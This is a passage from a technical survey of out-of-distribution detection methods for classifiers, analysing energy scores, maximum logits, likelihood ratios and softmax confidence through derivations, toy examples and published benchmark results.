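| Outliers | Likelihood ratio, PixelCNN++ | Discriminator against mutated images |
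|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.126 | 0.551 |
| Classrooms | 0.889 | 0.661 |
| Faces | 0.583 | 0.485 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.896 | 0.444 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.536 | 0.471 |
| OpenImages | 0.745 | 0.572 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.409 | 0.522 |

Ren and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.931 on SVHN, but the rerun gave 0.126. Bitterwolf and colleagues note the discrepancy without explaining it. On the seven sets other than uniform noise, the likelihood ratio averaged 0.597, only slightly better than the 0.571 of the plain PixelCNN++ density. The discriminator averaged 0.529. On this evidence, the mutated background does not fix density scores for natural images, and the method is hard to rely on when its result on the same pair of data sets can be either 0.93 or 0.13.

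Other choices of background fix one failure but create another. Xiao and colleagues' likelihood regret compares a model's density for an image before and after fine-tuning the model on that image alone. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests, it scored 0.874 on SVHN but only 0.148 on smoothed noise, where the plain VAE density scored 0.917.

Serrà and colleagues use an image compressor as the background. If the compressor needs c(x) bits to encode an image x, the implied outlier model is proportional to 2^(−c(x)), which makes simple images the most common outliers. Bomatter and colleagues tested this method with PNG as the compressor. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUC against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.782. For a flow trained on faces, it lowered the AUC against SVHN from 0.179 to 0.077, and against CIFAR-10 from 0.728 to 0.224. The SVHN results show that a background that suits one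 in-distribution may not suit another, even when the outliers are the same.

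## Energy scores

The energy score seems to provide a density without a generative model, and it can be computed from any trained classifier's logits with little extra computation. The name comes from physics, where lower-energy states are more probable, so the energy E(x) of an input is the negative of its energy score. Some people compute the score from an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. Others train the classifier further to make its energy low on in-distribution inputs and high on proxy outliers. The second method provably targets the optimal score, but the proof does not apply to the first.

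### Reading a density off a classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use a classifier's logits to define a joint model of inputs and labels, p_θ(x,y) = exp f_y(x) / Z. The constant Z makes the probabilities total one. Summing over the classes gives a density for the inputs alone:

log p_θ(x) = S(x) − log Z, where S(x) = log Σ_k exp f_k(x) is the energy score

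Dividing the joint model by this density gives back the usual softmax probabilities, so the reinterpretation leaves the classifier as it was.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, turned this into a detector. Z is too hard to compute for images, but it is the same for every input and so cannot affect the ranking. They conclude that the energy score is aligned with the density of the inputs and that confidence is not, because

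log max_k p̂(k|x) = max_k f_k(x) − S(x)

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for in-distribution inputs, so the subtraction removes some of the signal. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The wider gap is little evidence by itself, since AUC and FPR depend only on how a score orders the inputs, and both scores order this pair correctly.

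Their benchmark results are better evidence. Over six sets of outliers, replacing confidence with energy lowered the average FPR at 95% TPR from 51% to 33% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 80% to 74% for CIFAR-100. The average AUC for CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and the AUC fell on two of the sets, house numbers and textures. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) still repeat the argument from the constant Z in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

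### The level of the logits is free

The weak step is treating p_θ(x) as p(x|i). The logits define the density p_θ(x), and ordinary training does nothing to make it match p(x|i).

Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy score but not the class probabilities, as the two-logit example in the first section showed. The amount can be any function c(x) of the input. Adding it raises the energy score S(x) by c(x) but leaves the cross-entropy loss, −log p̂(y|x), unchanged, because the loss depends only on the class probabilities. Choosing c(x) = s(x) − S(x) turns the energy score into s(x), for any function s. Two classifiers can therefore have the same class probabilities and the same loss but rank inputs by energy in opposite orders.

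Grathwohl and colleagues trained the network to use this "extra degree of freedom" by adding a second objective, which raises log p_θ(x) on training images and lowers it on images sampled from the model. Liu and colleagues left out this objective and considered avoiding such unstable training an advantage.

NeurIPS's reviews of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) include a good question about the difference. One reviewer asked why energy worked so much better than Grathwohl and colleagues' log p_θ(x), when the two should differ only by a constant. They differ by a constant within one network, but these were two networks with different training. The AUCs, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, were:

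| Network and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as a density model, log p_θ(x) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Trained as a density model, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Training the energy to follow the density gave a worse detector than omitting that training. The networks differ in other ways, and the density model may be a poor fit, but the result still makes it hard to attribute the success of ordinary energy to its tracking the density.

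Something does fix the level of the logits in an ordinary network. Most classifiers compute them with a linear last layer, f_k(x) = w_k·h(x) + b_k, where h(x) is the feature vector. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to f_k is p̂(k|x), minus one if k is the correct class, so the K slopes add up to zero. Plain gradient descent on this loss therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors w_k. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, pulls that sum towards zero. In the limit, the logits of every input add up to the same constant A. Since f_k(x) = log p̂(k|x) + S(x), adding over the classes gives

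S(x) = A/K − (1/K) Σ_k log p̂(k|x)

In this limit the energy score depends only on the class probabilities, so it contains no separate information about the density. It differs from confidence because it also depends on the small probabilities. With A = 0 and three classes, for example, the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) give an energy score of 2.03 and (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001) give 3.87, though the confidence is 0.90 both times. Real networks can be some distance from this limit, because training stops early and some optimizers rescale the step for each weight separately.

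Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, treat shifts in the logits as a nuisance to suppress. They classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, and their detector averages each node's energy with its neighbours', so one extreme value distorts the scores of several nodes. They added two penalties to training, one on variation in the sum of the logits and one on variation in their overall size. On nodes with manipulated links, in three citation networks, the average FPR at 95% TPR fell from 64% to 36%. Holding the sum constant removes the variation that was supposed to represent the density, yet detection improved, though the second penalty may account for part of the gain.

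### The outliers an energy score assumes

Even an energy score that does not track density is optimal for some outliers. The first section's recipe for finding them, with g as the exponential function, gives

p(x|o) = p(x|i) exp(−S(x)) / C

where C is the average of exp(−S(x)) over in-distribution inputs. Then

log [ p(x|i) / p(x|o) ] = S(x) + log C

This requires C to be finite, which holds whenever the energy score has a lower bound. For images it always does, because pixel values lie in a bounded range and a network's logits vary continuously with them. The energy score of any image classifier is therefore a log density ratio, up to a constant.

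Gaussian classes make the denominator explicit. Suppose class k has share π_k, mean μ_k and a covariance matrix V that all classes have in common. Linear discriminant analysis, the textbook classifier for this case, uses the logits

f_k(x) = μ_kᵀV⁻¹x − ½ μ_kᵀV⁻¹μ_k + log π_k

and softmax turns these into exactly the right class posterior. Write N(x; μ, V) for the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance V. Expanding the square in its exponent gives

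N(x; μ_k, V) = N(x; 0, V) exp( μ_kᵀV⁻¹x − ½ μ_kᵀV⁻¹μ_k )

Multiplying by π_k and adding over the classes turns the left side into p(x|i) and the right side into N(x; 0, V) exp S(x). Therefore

S(x) = log p(x|i) − log N(x; 0, V)

The implied outliers follow a Gaussian with the same covariance as the classes, centred on the origin.

With one feature and two equally common classes, at −2 and 2 with variance 1, the energy score is log cosh(2x) − 2:

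| x | Density p(x\|i) | Energy score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 1.3 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 5.3 | 0.9999999 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 17.3 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The energy score rates x = 10, which lies eight standard deviations from the nearer class mean, as far more in-distribution than an ordinary input at x = 2. It is close to the worst possible score for detecting distant outliers.

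The energy score is the best available score for outliers between the classes. Against the implied outliers, which have mean 0 and variance 1, it has an AUC of 0.855. At 95% TPR it accepts 67% of them. The density detector accepts more than 99.9%, because at that TPR it flags only inputs more than 3.6 from the origin, and these outliers almost never lie that far out.

Confidence in this example is 1/(1 + exp(−4|x|)). It increases with |x|, and so does log cosh(2x), so confidence and energy rank all inputs identically. Liu and colleagues' contrast between a score aligned with density and one that isn't disappears here. (The integral defining Z is also infinite in this case, so p_θ(x) does not exist as a density on the whole line, though the implied outlier density does.)

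Even the centre of the implied outliers can be chosen freely. Measuring x from a point m instead of from zero adds the same function of x to every logit, which moves the outliers' mean to m without changing the class probabilities.

*Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same failure geometrically. With Gaussian classes, a logit measures how far an input lies beyond a flat boundary, while the class density depends on the distance to the class mean. The paper's two-dimensional example shows a distant outlier getting a higher logit than a typical member of the class.

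### Shifting the logits back to the density

Adding the right shift to the logits should turn the energy score into a measure of density. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) does this for Gaussian classes with equal shares, and illustrates it with the same two classes at −2 and 2. Its GEM score is the energy of the logits −½ d_k(x), where d_k(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class k. These differ from the linear-discriminant logits only by −½ xᵀV⁻¹x and a constant, both common to all classes, so the class probabilities stay the same, but the energy becomes the log density plus a constant. Lemma 1 states that a threshold on GEM accepts exactly the inputs whose density exceeds a corresponding level.

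They call that density detector "ideal", which it is against uniform outliers. But their guarantees concern Gaussian outliers with the same covariance as the classes. Theorem 1 first bounds the average of exp(GEM) over such outliers. Let α_k be half the Mahalanobis distance between the outliers' mean and the mean of class k. An outlier either strays more than α_k from its own mean, or stays at least α_k away from the class mean. In the first case class k adds at most 1 to the sum inside GEM's logarithm, and in the second at most exp(−α_k²/2). The average is therefore no more than

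Σ_k [ P(outlier strays more than α_k) + exp(−α_k²/2) ]

which goes to zero as the outliers move away. A second bound limits the gap between the in-distribution average and the outlier average to Σ_k α_k, so the gap closes as the outliers approach the classes.

Averages of exp(GEM) are a poor guide to error rates when there are many features. With 512 features, an in-distribution input's own class adds only 2⁻²⁵⁶ to exp(GEM) on average, so the difference between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution averages can be tiny even when the detector works well.

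Morteza and Li also ran simulations with outliers centred on the origin, the case in which plain linear-discriminant energy is optimal and GEM generally is not. One of their settings has 512 features with unit variance and ten class means at distance 10 from the origin in perpendicular directions. A direct calculation gives GEM an FPR of about 32% at 95% TPR in this setting, while the plain energy score accepts practically no outliers.

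They report that detection gets harder as the number of features grows, and attribute this to the curse of dimensionality. A simpler explanation is that a density adds up random variation in the directions that do not separate the classes. Inliers and outliers have the same distribution in those directions, so they cancel in a density ratio.

Neither score is consistently better on real images. Morteza and Li fitted the Gaussians to a network's features and compared GEM with ordinary energy on six sets of outliers. For CIFAR-100, GEM lowered the FPR at 95% TPR from 74% to 57%. For CIFAR-10, GEM raised the FPR from 33% to 37%, though the AUC improved slightly.

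### Maximum-logit scores

The maximum logit, max_k f_k(x), is a simpler alternative to the energy score. It lies within log K of the energy score and changes by the same c(x) when the logits shift, so it has the same freedom. Its implied outlier density is proportional to p(x|i) exp(−max_k f_k(x)), which is the energy score's outlier density divided by the confidence. Compared with the energy score, the maximum logit therefore suits outliers that are more common, by a factor of up to K, where the classifier cannot decide between classes.

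Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, compare the three scores term by term. For a given largest logit, raising any other logit raises the energy score, lowers the confidence and leaves the maximum logit unchanged. They then tested classifiers of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The FPRs at 95% TPR were:

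| Network | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

The best-performing score differs from network to network. If energy measured the density of the data, how it compares with the other scores should not depend so heavily on the architecture. Shijo and colleagues therefore choose which ranks of logit to use, and with which sign, separately for each network. They base this choice on artificial outliers, built from blended training images and from unusual feature vectors, so it depends on an outlier model.

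*TriScore* (2026) instead subtracts each class's average logit over in-distribution data before computing the energy, because some classes have systematically larger logits than others. This correction makes the implied outliers more common where the classifier favours classes with high average logits. It subtracts the same averages from every input's logits, so it cannot undo a shift that varies between inputs.

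No adjustment of the logits helps detect outliers that differ from inliers only in features the last layer doesn't use. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a bound on how far apart the energy scores of inliers and outliers can be, on average. One term measures their difference in the feature directions the last layer uses, and the other is their difference in the remaining directions, multiplied by the layer's sensitivity to those directions. When both terms are small, the score distributions nearly coincide, however unusual the outliers are in the remaining directions. The same bound holds for confidence, with a different constant.

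### Training the energy on proxy outliers

Liu and colleagues' second method makes use of the free level. They continue training the classifier with its usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the energy:

average over in-distribution inputs of max(0, E(x) − m_in)²
+ average over proxy outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

The margins satisfy m_in < m_out. The first term penalizes in-distribution inputs with energy above m_in, and the second penalizes outliers with energy below m_out. If the margins were reversed, neither term would penalize energies between them, so the loss could be zero without separating the two kinds of input.

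Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the ideal solution in their Theorem 3. Adding a common amount to the logits changes the energy without touching the class probabilities, so an unconstrained model can minimize the cross-entropy and the energy penalty separately. The class probabilities come out as p(y|x,i), as in ordinary training. For the energy, write p for p(i|x), with equal weight on the two kinds of input. The expected penalty at x is proportional to

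p · max(0, E − m_in)² + (1 − p) · max(0, m_out − E)²

For p strictly between 0 and 1, the minimum lies between the margins. Setting the slope there to zero gives p(E − m_in) = (1 − p)(m_out − E), and hence

E(x) = m_out − p(i|x) (m_out − m_in)

The energy score, −E(x), is a strictly increasing function of p(i|x), so it is equivalent to the output of an ideal binary discriminator between the same in-distribution data and proxy outliers.

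For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' best margins were −23 and −5. With these margins, an input with a posterior of 0.9 has an ideal energy of −5 − 0.9 × 18 = −21.2, and one with a posterior of 0.5 has an ideal energy of −14. The first input's density ratio is nine times the second's, but reading the scores as log densities would make the first input about 1,300 times as probable (e^7.2). After this training, the energy score (the negative energy) is a rescaled probability, and subtracting 5 from it and dividing by 18 recovers the posterior.

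Substituting q = (m_out − E)/(m_out − m_in) turns the penalty between the margins into a multiple of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², the squared error of a discriminator with output q. With plain hinge terms instead of squared ones, the slope between the margins would be the constant 2p − 1, so the ideal energy would be m_in for every posterior above one half and m_out for every posterior below it. Such a score would separate likely inliers from likely outliers but could not rank the inputs within either group.

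The margins affect training but not the ideal ranking. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies. The difference was stable, but the energies drifted, since adding one constant to all of them leaves that loss unchanged. They found that setting m_in too low makes training harder. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease images, instead sets both margins from the energies that an already trained classifier gives to validation inliers and outliers.

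Wu and colleagues (2022) object that the two parts of the loss conflict. To lower the energy of an in-distribution input, the gradient of the energy term raises all of its logits, including those of the wrong classes, which the cross-entropy gradient lowers. Theorem 3 shows that an unconstrained model can satisfy both terms at the end of training. The conflict may still hinder a finite network during training, and the ideal solution is optimal only for outliers distributed like the proxies.

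## Classifier confidence

Every classifier with a softmax output already computes a confidence score, so using it for detection costs nothing. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for later methods to beat. Their case was empirical. A classifier tends to give its top class a lower probability on outliers, and on inputs it gets wrong, than on inputs it gets right. They checked this on images, text and speech, and some of the AUCs for detecting outliers were:

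| Training data | Outliers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 |
| Handwritten digits | Characters in printed typefaces | 0.85 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | Five other newsgroup topics | 0.75 |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 0.80 |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 0.61 |

The weakest result came from the outliers closest to the training data. A classifier trained on newspapers to label each word's part of speech had an average confidence of 93% on weblogs, which read much like newspapers. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, similar to its 80% average on the test images it misclassified.

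### The outliers that confidence assumes

Write m(x) for the highest class posterior, the largest p(y|x,i) over the classes y, and suppose for now that the classifier outputs it exactly. The in-distribution posterior p(i|x) increases with the density ratio p(x|i)/p(x|o). Confidence is therefore equivalent to p(i|x) if and only if

p(x|o) / p(x|i) = h( m(x) ) for some strictly decreasing function h

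For AUC alone, h may also have flat stretches, because inputs with equal posteriors can come in any order.

This demanding condition requires inputs with the same confidence to have the same density ratio, so nothing else about an input can help identify which distribution it came from. Outliers must also become more common relative to in-distribution inputs as confidence falls. The outlier density, p(x|i) h(m(x)), is the in-distribution density with extra weight on low-confidence inputs, so an input that could never come from the training distribution could never be an outlier either.

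The simplest choice is to make h proportional to 1 − m(x). This is the probability that the best possible classifier mislabels x, so these outliers have the same distribution as the in-distribution inputs that it gets wrong. In the toy world they look like this:

| Input | In-distribution probability | Confidence | Outlier probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.114 | 3.51 |
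| b | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.171 | 1.76 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.712 | 0.35 |
| d | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 17.55 |

The ratio and confidence both rank the inputs d, a, b, c. Confidence has an AUC of 0.754 and an FPR at 95% TPR of 86%, compared with 0.707 and 99.7% for density. No score can do better than confidence against these outliers. They occur in the same places as in-distribution inputs, so even a Bayes-optimal score can miss most of them.

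### Curation as a source of ambiguous outliers

The best argument that real outliers look like this comes from the way people build datasets. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, points out that the students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told to leave out an image when in doubt, and that the dataset's creator then checked every label. The makers of ImageNet required several paid annotators to agree before they included an image. Both procedures remove ambiguous images, but nothing filters them out of a deployed classifier's inputs.

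Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, turned this into an outlier model. Someone draws a candidate image x and shows it to S annotators, who label it independently. Each chooses class y with probability p_y(x), and an annotator who sees no right answer picks at random. The image enters the dataset only if all S labels agree. The probability that everyone chooses y is p_y(x)^S, so the probability that the image is kept is

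k(x) = Σ_y p_y(x)^S

and the probability of exclusion is 1 − k(x). Asked whether a picture of a radio shows a cat or a dog, three annotators who guess at random will agree a quarter of the time, and ten will agree about once in 500.

Let the kept images be the in-distribution and the excluded ones the outliers. If candidates have density p(x), Bayes' rule gives p(x|i) ∝ p(x) k(x) and p(x|o) ∝ p(x) (1 − k(x)). The density of the candidates cancels in the ratio:

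p(x|i) / p(x|o) ∝ k(x) / ( 1 − k(x) )

The optimal score is therefore k(x), which depends only on class probabilities. Anyone who knows how the annotators would label x can compute the score without a density model or a sample of outliers.

With two classes, k(x) ranks inputs in the same order as confidence. If the larger probability is m, then k = m^S + (1 − m)^S. Its derivative with respect to m, S(m^(S−1) − (1 − m)^(S−1)), is positive whenever m is above one half and S is at least 2.

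With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. For S = 2 annotators, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) give k = 0.50, while (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) give k = 0.40. The second image has higher confidence, but the annotators are more likely to agree on the first because they have only two labels to choose from. Since k lies between m^S and m^(S−1), the largest probability m mostly determines the ranking by k when S is large. In this example, the two rankings agree when there are eight or more annotators.

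There is a further complication, because a classifier trained on the kept images does not learn p_y(x). Given that all the annotators agreed, the probability that they agreed on y is

q_y(x) = p_y(x)^S / Σ_j p_j(x)^S

Aitchison derives this formula as the label probability for curated data. It sharpens the annotators' probabilities, so with two classes and ten annotators, 0.6 becomes 0.98. Sharpening preserves the ranking of images when there are two classes, but with more it can undo the benefit of having many annotators. Suppose there are ten classes and ten annotators. One image has probability 0.2 for its top class and 0.089 for each of the other nine. Another has 0.55 and 0.45 for two classes and zero for the rest. An ideal classifier has a confidence of 0.997 on the first image and 0.88 on the second, although the second is about 28,000 times as likely to survive curation. Sharpened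 confidence depends on the ratios between the top class's probability and the others, so it can be high even when the top probability is low.

Curation therefore justifies a slightly different score. Raising the learned probabilities to the power 1/S and rescaling them recovers p_y(x), and the optimal score becomes

k(x) = ( Σ_y q_y(x)^(1/S) )^(−S)

Raising probabilities to the power 1/S is the same as dividing the logits by S before the softmax. Liang, Li and Srikant had already found in 2017 that dividing the logits by a constant and slightly altering the inputs improves detection. The curation model is one possible explanation for why the division helps.

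The evidence for the model is indirect. Bayesian neural networks average the predictions of many plausible settings of the weights. Aitchison developed the model to explain why these networks predict better when researchers artificially concentrate the average on the settings that fit the data best, as if every label counted several times. Counting labels this way is correct if each label in a curated dataset stands for several agreeing annotators. The benefit almost disappeared when Aitchison trained on about 50 separate human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. It was much larger on galaxy photographs that volunteers had agreed about than on randomly chosen ones.

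These results suggest that curation affects what networks learn from labels, but they do not show that the outliers encountered in deployment resemble the images that annotators rejected. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) adds that real datasets often include images despite some disagreement among annotators. With two classes, this does not change the ranking, because the chance of reaching any fixed level of agreement still rises with m.

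### Testing the curation model

In the curation model, the images whose class probabilities matter most are excluded from the training set. The training images for a cat-and-dog classifier almost certainly include no radios, so nothing in training leads the network to give a radio equal probabilities of being a cat or a dog. Wang and Aitchison illustrate this with two crescent-shaped classes of points in the plane. An ordinary classifier predicted one class with certainty at nearly every location, however remote, except in a narrow band along its decision boundary.

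They therefore also trained on proxy outliers. Their loss is −log P(all agree on y) for a labelled image and −log P(annotators disagree) for a proxy outlier, with S fixed at 10 and an extra parameter for how common disagreement is. Disagreement is most probable when all classes are equally likely, so the loss trains the network towards equal probabilities on the proxies. Outlier exposure, a method from 2018, also trains towards equal probabilities on proxy outliers, but without a probabilistic justification. In the crescent example, the network trained with the new loss gave no clear class to points away from the data.

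For images, they trained a Bayesian neural network in this way on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, using reduced ImageNet photographs as proxies. They compared it with a Bayesian network that saw no proxies and with an ordinary network trained by outlier exposure. The score in each case was the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, with low entropy indicating an in-distribution input. The AUCs on photographs were:

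| In-distribution | Outliers | Bayesian, no proxies | Outlier exposure | Bayesian, curation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.904 | 0.933 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.760 | 0.752 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.810 | 0.779 | 0.897 |

The curation method had an AUC of 1.000 on all three kinds of synthetic image (two of random noise and one of blobs), while the other two methods ranged from 0.80 to 0.96.

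The gains are large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curation loss. The winning method is the only one that combines proxies with Bayesian averaging, and Wang and Aitchison did not report results for an ordinary network trained with their loss or a Bayesian network trained with outlier exposure. The proxies also fit the theory poorly. ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, cats and trucks, which CIFAR-10's annotators would have labelled without hesitation, yet the loss treats them all as images on which annotators disagree.

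They state that their model covers only outliers without a well-defined class. A digit from a different source can be unlike anything in the training set and still have an obvious label. Annotators would agree on that label, so the digit is not an outlier under this model.

### When one class is missing from training

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, study a kind of outlier that might seem to suit confidence. The deployed system meets inputs from L classes, but its training data cover only L − 1 of them, and inputs from the missing class are the outliers. Let u(x) be the probability that an input x met in deployment belongs to the missing class, and let π be that class's overall share. Bayes' rule gives

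p(x|i) / p(x|o) = [ (1 − u(x)) / u(x) ] · [ π / (1 − π) ]

The ratio falls as u(x) rises, so the optimal detector flags x when u(x) exceeds a threshold t (the first half of their Lemma 3.2). The threshold depends on π and on the losses assigned to the two errors. If flagging every in-distribution input would incur the same total loss as accepting every outlier, t equals π, and the detector flags an input when the missing class is more likely for that input than overall.

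The classifier has learned only the relative probabilities of the known classes. Its probability for a known class y is the deployment probability of y divided by 1 − u(x), where u(x) is the probability that x belongs to the missing class. This division makes the known-class probabilities sum to one, but it removes u(x), which the detector needs. Suppose one input has probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for two known classes and 0 for the missing class, while another has 0.45 and 0.05 for the known classes and 0.5 for the missing class. The classifier's confidence is 0.9 on both, since 0.45 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9.

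In Example 3.3, the known classes are equally likely at every input, so confidence is 1/(L − 1) everywhere, while u(x) can vary freely. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input, with u = 0.1 for the first and u = 0.9 for the second. The first kind makes up 90% of the in-distribution inputs and 10% of the outliers, and the second kind makes up the rest. Ranking by u(x) gives an AUC of 0.90, while ranking by confidence gives 0.50 because confidence is constant.

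According to Lemma 3.4, class probabilities can be chosen so that confidence thresholding disagrees with the optimal detector at every threshold. The two-kind example proves this for equal costs, because a threshold on a constant score either flags everything or accepts everything, whereas the optimal detector flags only the second kind. Moving the two values of u closer to 0 and 1 extends the result to any fixed positive costs. The lemma is true but requires u(x) to vary, and the published proof gives every input the same u(x). This makes the in-distribution and outlier densities identical, so no detector could tell them apart. The proof also swaps "accept" and "reject".

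The second half of Lemma 3.2 rewrites the optimal rule in terms of confidence. Let M(x) be the largest deployment probability of any known class, so that m(x) = M(x)/(1 − u(x)). The optimal detector flags x when

m(x) ≥ M(x) / (1 − t)

Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that it is optimal to flag inputs with high confidence, the "precise opposite" of the usual rule. But the threshold on the right varies with x. Substituting for m(x) puts M(x) on both sides, where it cancels, and what remains is u(x) ≥ t. The direction of the inequality has no significance, since the same rule can be written as

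m(x) ≤ m(x) · u(x) / t

which appears to flag inputs with low confidence. "Opposite" is accurate only for inputs with the same M(x), where a larger u(x) does mean higher confidence. In general M(x) changes too, because a likelier missing class leaves less probability for the known ones.

Lemma 3.2 shows that the optimal rule depends on u(x), not on confidence as such. Confidence is optimal here when u(x) is a decreasing function of m(x), which is the same condition as in the general case. It would work well if the missing animals looked like something between a cat and a dog, and badly if they were wolves, which look mainly like dogs. Confidence was informative in Hendrycks and Gimpel's text experiments, which used missing classes. The AUC was 0.75 with five newsgroup topics missing, 0.92 with two of eight news subjects missing, and 0.95 with 12 of 52 missing. The counterexample shows that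 no guarantee is possible, but these results suggest that missing topics in text are often at least somewhat ambiguous to the classifier.

### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, extend the objection to every detector built on a classifier trained only on in-distribution data. Confidence reflects how sure the classifier is about which known label applies (label uncertainty), while detection depends on whether the input came from a different distribution (OOD uncertainty). They argue that no adjustment of the score can turn one into the other. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier may be confident about an airplane if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs.

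Some of the evidence concerns in-distribution inputs with low confidence. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Classifiers assign much lower confidence to these images than to others, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the training set, with an AUC of only about 0.6. These ambiguous images are also evidence against the curation model, because they remain in ImageNet even though its makers required annotators to agree.

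Other evidence concerns outliers with high confidence. A small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was distributed almost exactly as it was on real trucks. On a set of striped textures, ImageNet classifiers did about as well as chance. Li and colleagues also tested 14 large networks on three sets of outliers, and confidence had an average FPR at 95% TPR of 66.5%. The smallest and largest of these networks had the following rates:

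| Outliers | ResNet-18 | ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 83% | 56% |
| Textures | 71% | 48% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 74% | 45% |

Confidence accepts 66.5% of outliers on average, compared with 95% for an uninformative score. This makes it useful for ranking but too weak to rely on as a safeguard. The larger network, pre-trained on a huge collection of internet images, does clearly better but still accepts about half the outliers.

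They also found high FPRs in language tasks. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR of 96% on sentence pairs derived from image captions and 83% on pairs made from questions and Wikipedia text. The caption pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so a confident answer may be correct. Whether accepting these pairs is a mistake depends on what counts as an outlier. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the detection task "notoriously ill-defined" and note that researchers disagree about whether to include shifts that leave the labels unchanged.

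A common response to overconfidence is to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having limited data. Li and colleagues argue that this part vanishes as in-distribution data accumulate, even though outliers can still occur. In their experiment, detection got worse as they added training data. But they were Bayesian only about a linear last layer on fixed features, which enough data will determine completely. In-distribution data don't necessarily determine a more flexible network's output far from the data, so the argument is weaker for full networks.

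Uncertainty about an input's label differs from uncertainty about whether the input comes from another distribution, but a score based on label uncertainty can still rank inputs correctly. The two kinds of uncertainty give the same ranking exactly when the condition on h holds. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, but that probability depends on an outlier model.

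They also tested a more direct method, training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "anything else" class. It recognized bottles and cans as outliers but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. The extra class addresses the right question but still depends on an assumption about the outliers. They also acknowledge that confidence tends to remain among the best methods on current benchmarks, which needs explaining if it measures the wrong thing.

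### Why confidence works moderately well

The exact class posterior cannot explain why classifier confidence detects outliers on benchmarks that pair one well-curated dataset with an unrelated one. If every image in a dataset has an unambiguous label, the ideal confidence is 1 on all of them, and the class posterior is undefined for an image that could never occur in the dataset. Confidence must therefore succeed on these benchmarks mostly because of how trained networks behave on inputs for which their training does not determine the answer.

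In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note that published AUCs for confidence range from 0.75 to 0.99, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute confidence's performance to two tendencies of trained networks, one in the last layer and one in the layers before it.

The last layer computes each logit from a feature vector z and a weight vector for the class. Training tends to give the weight vectors similar lengths and to spread them evenly, so that the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. The features of each class form a tight cluster in the direction of its weight vector, which leaves a large region between the clusters where confidence is low. One experiment tested whether this arrangement matters by freezing the last layer of a small digit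 classifier in various patterns and training the rest. Accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but only the evenly spread pattern and a normally trained last layer gave high AUCs for distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing.

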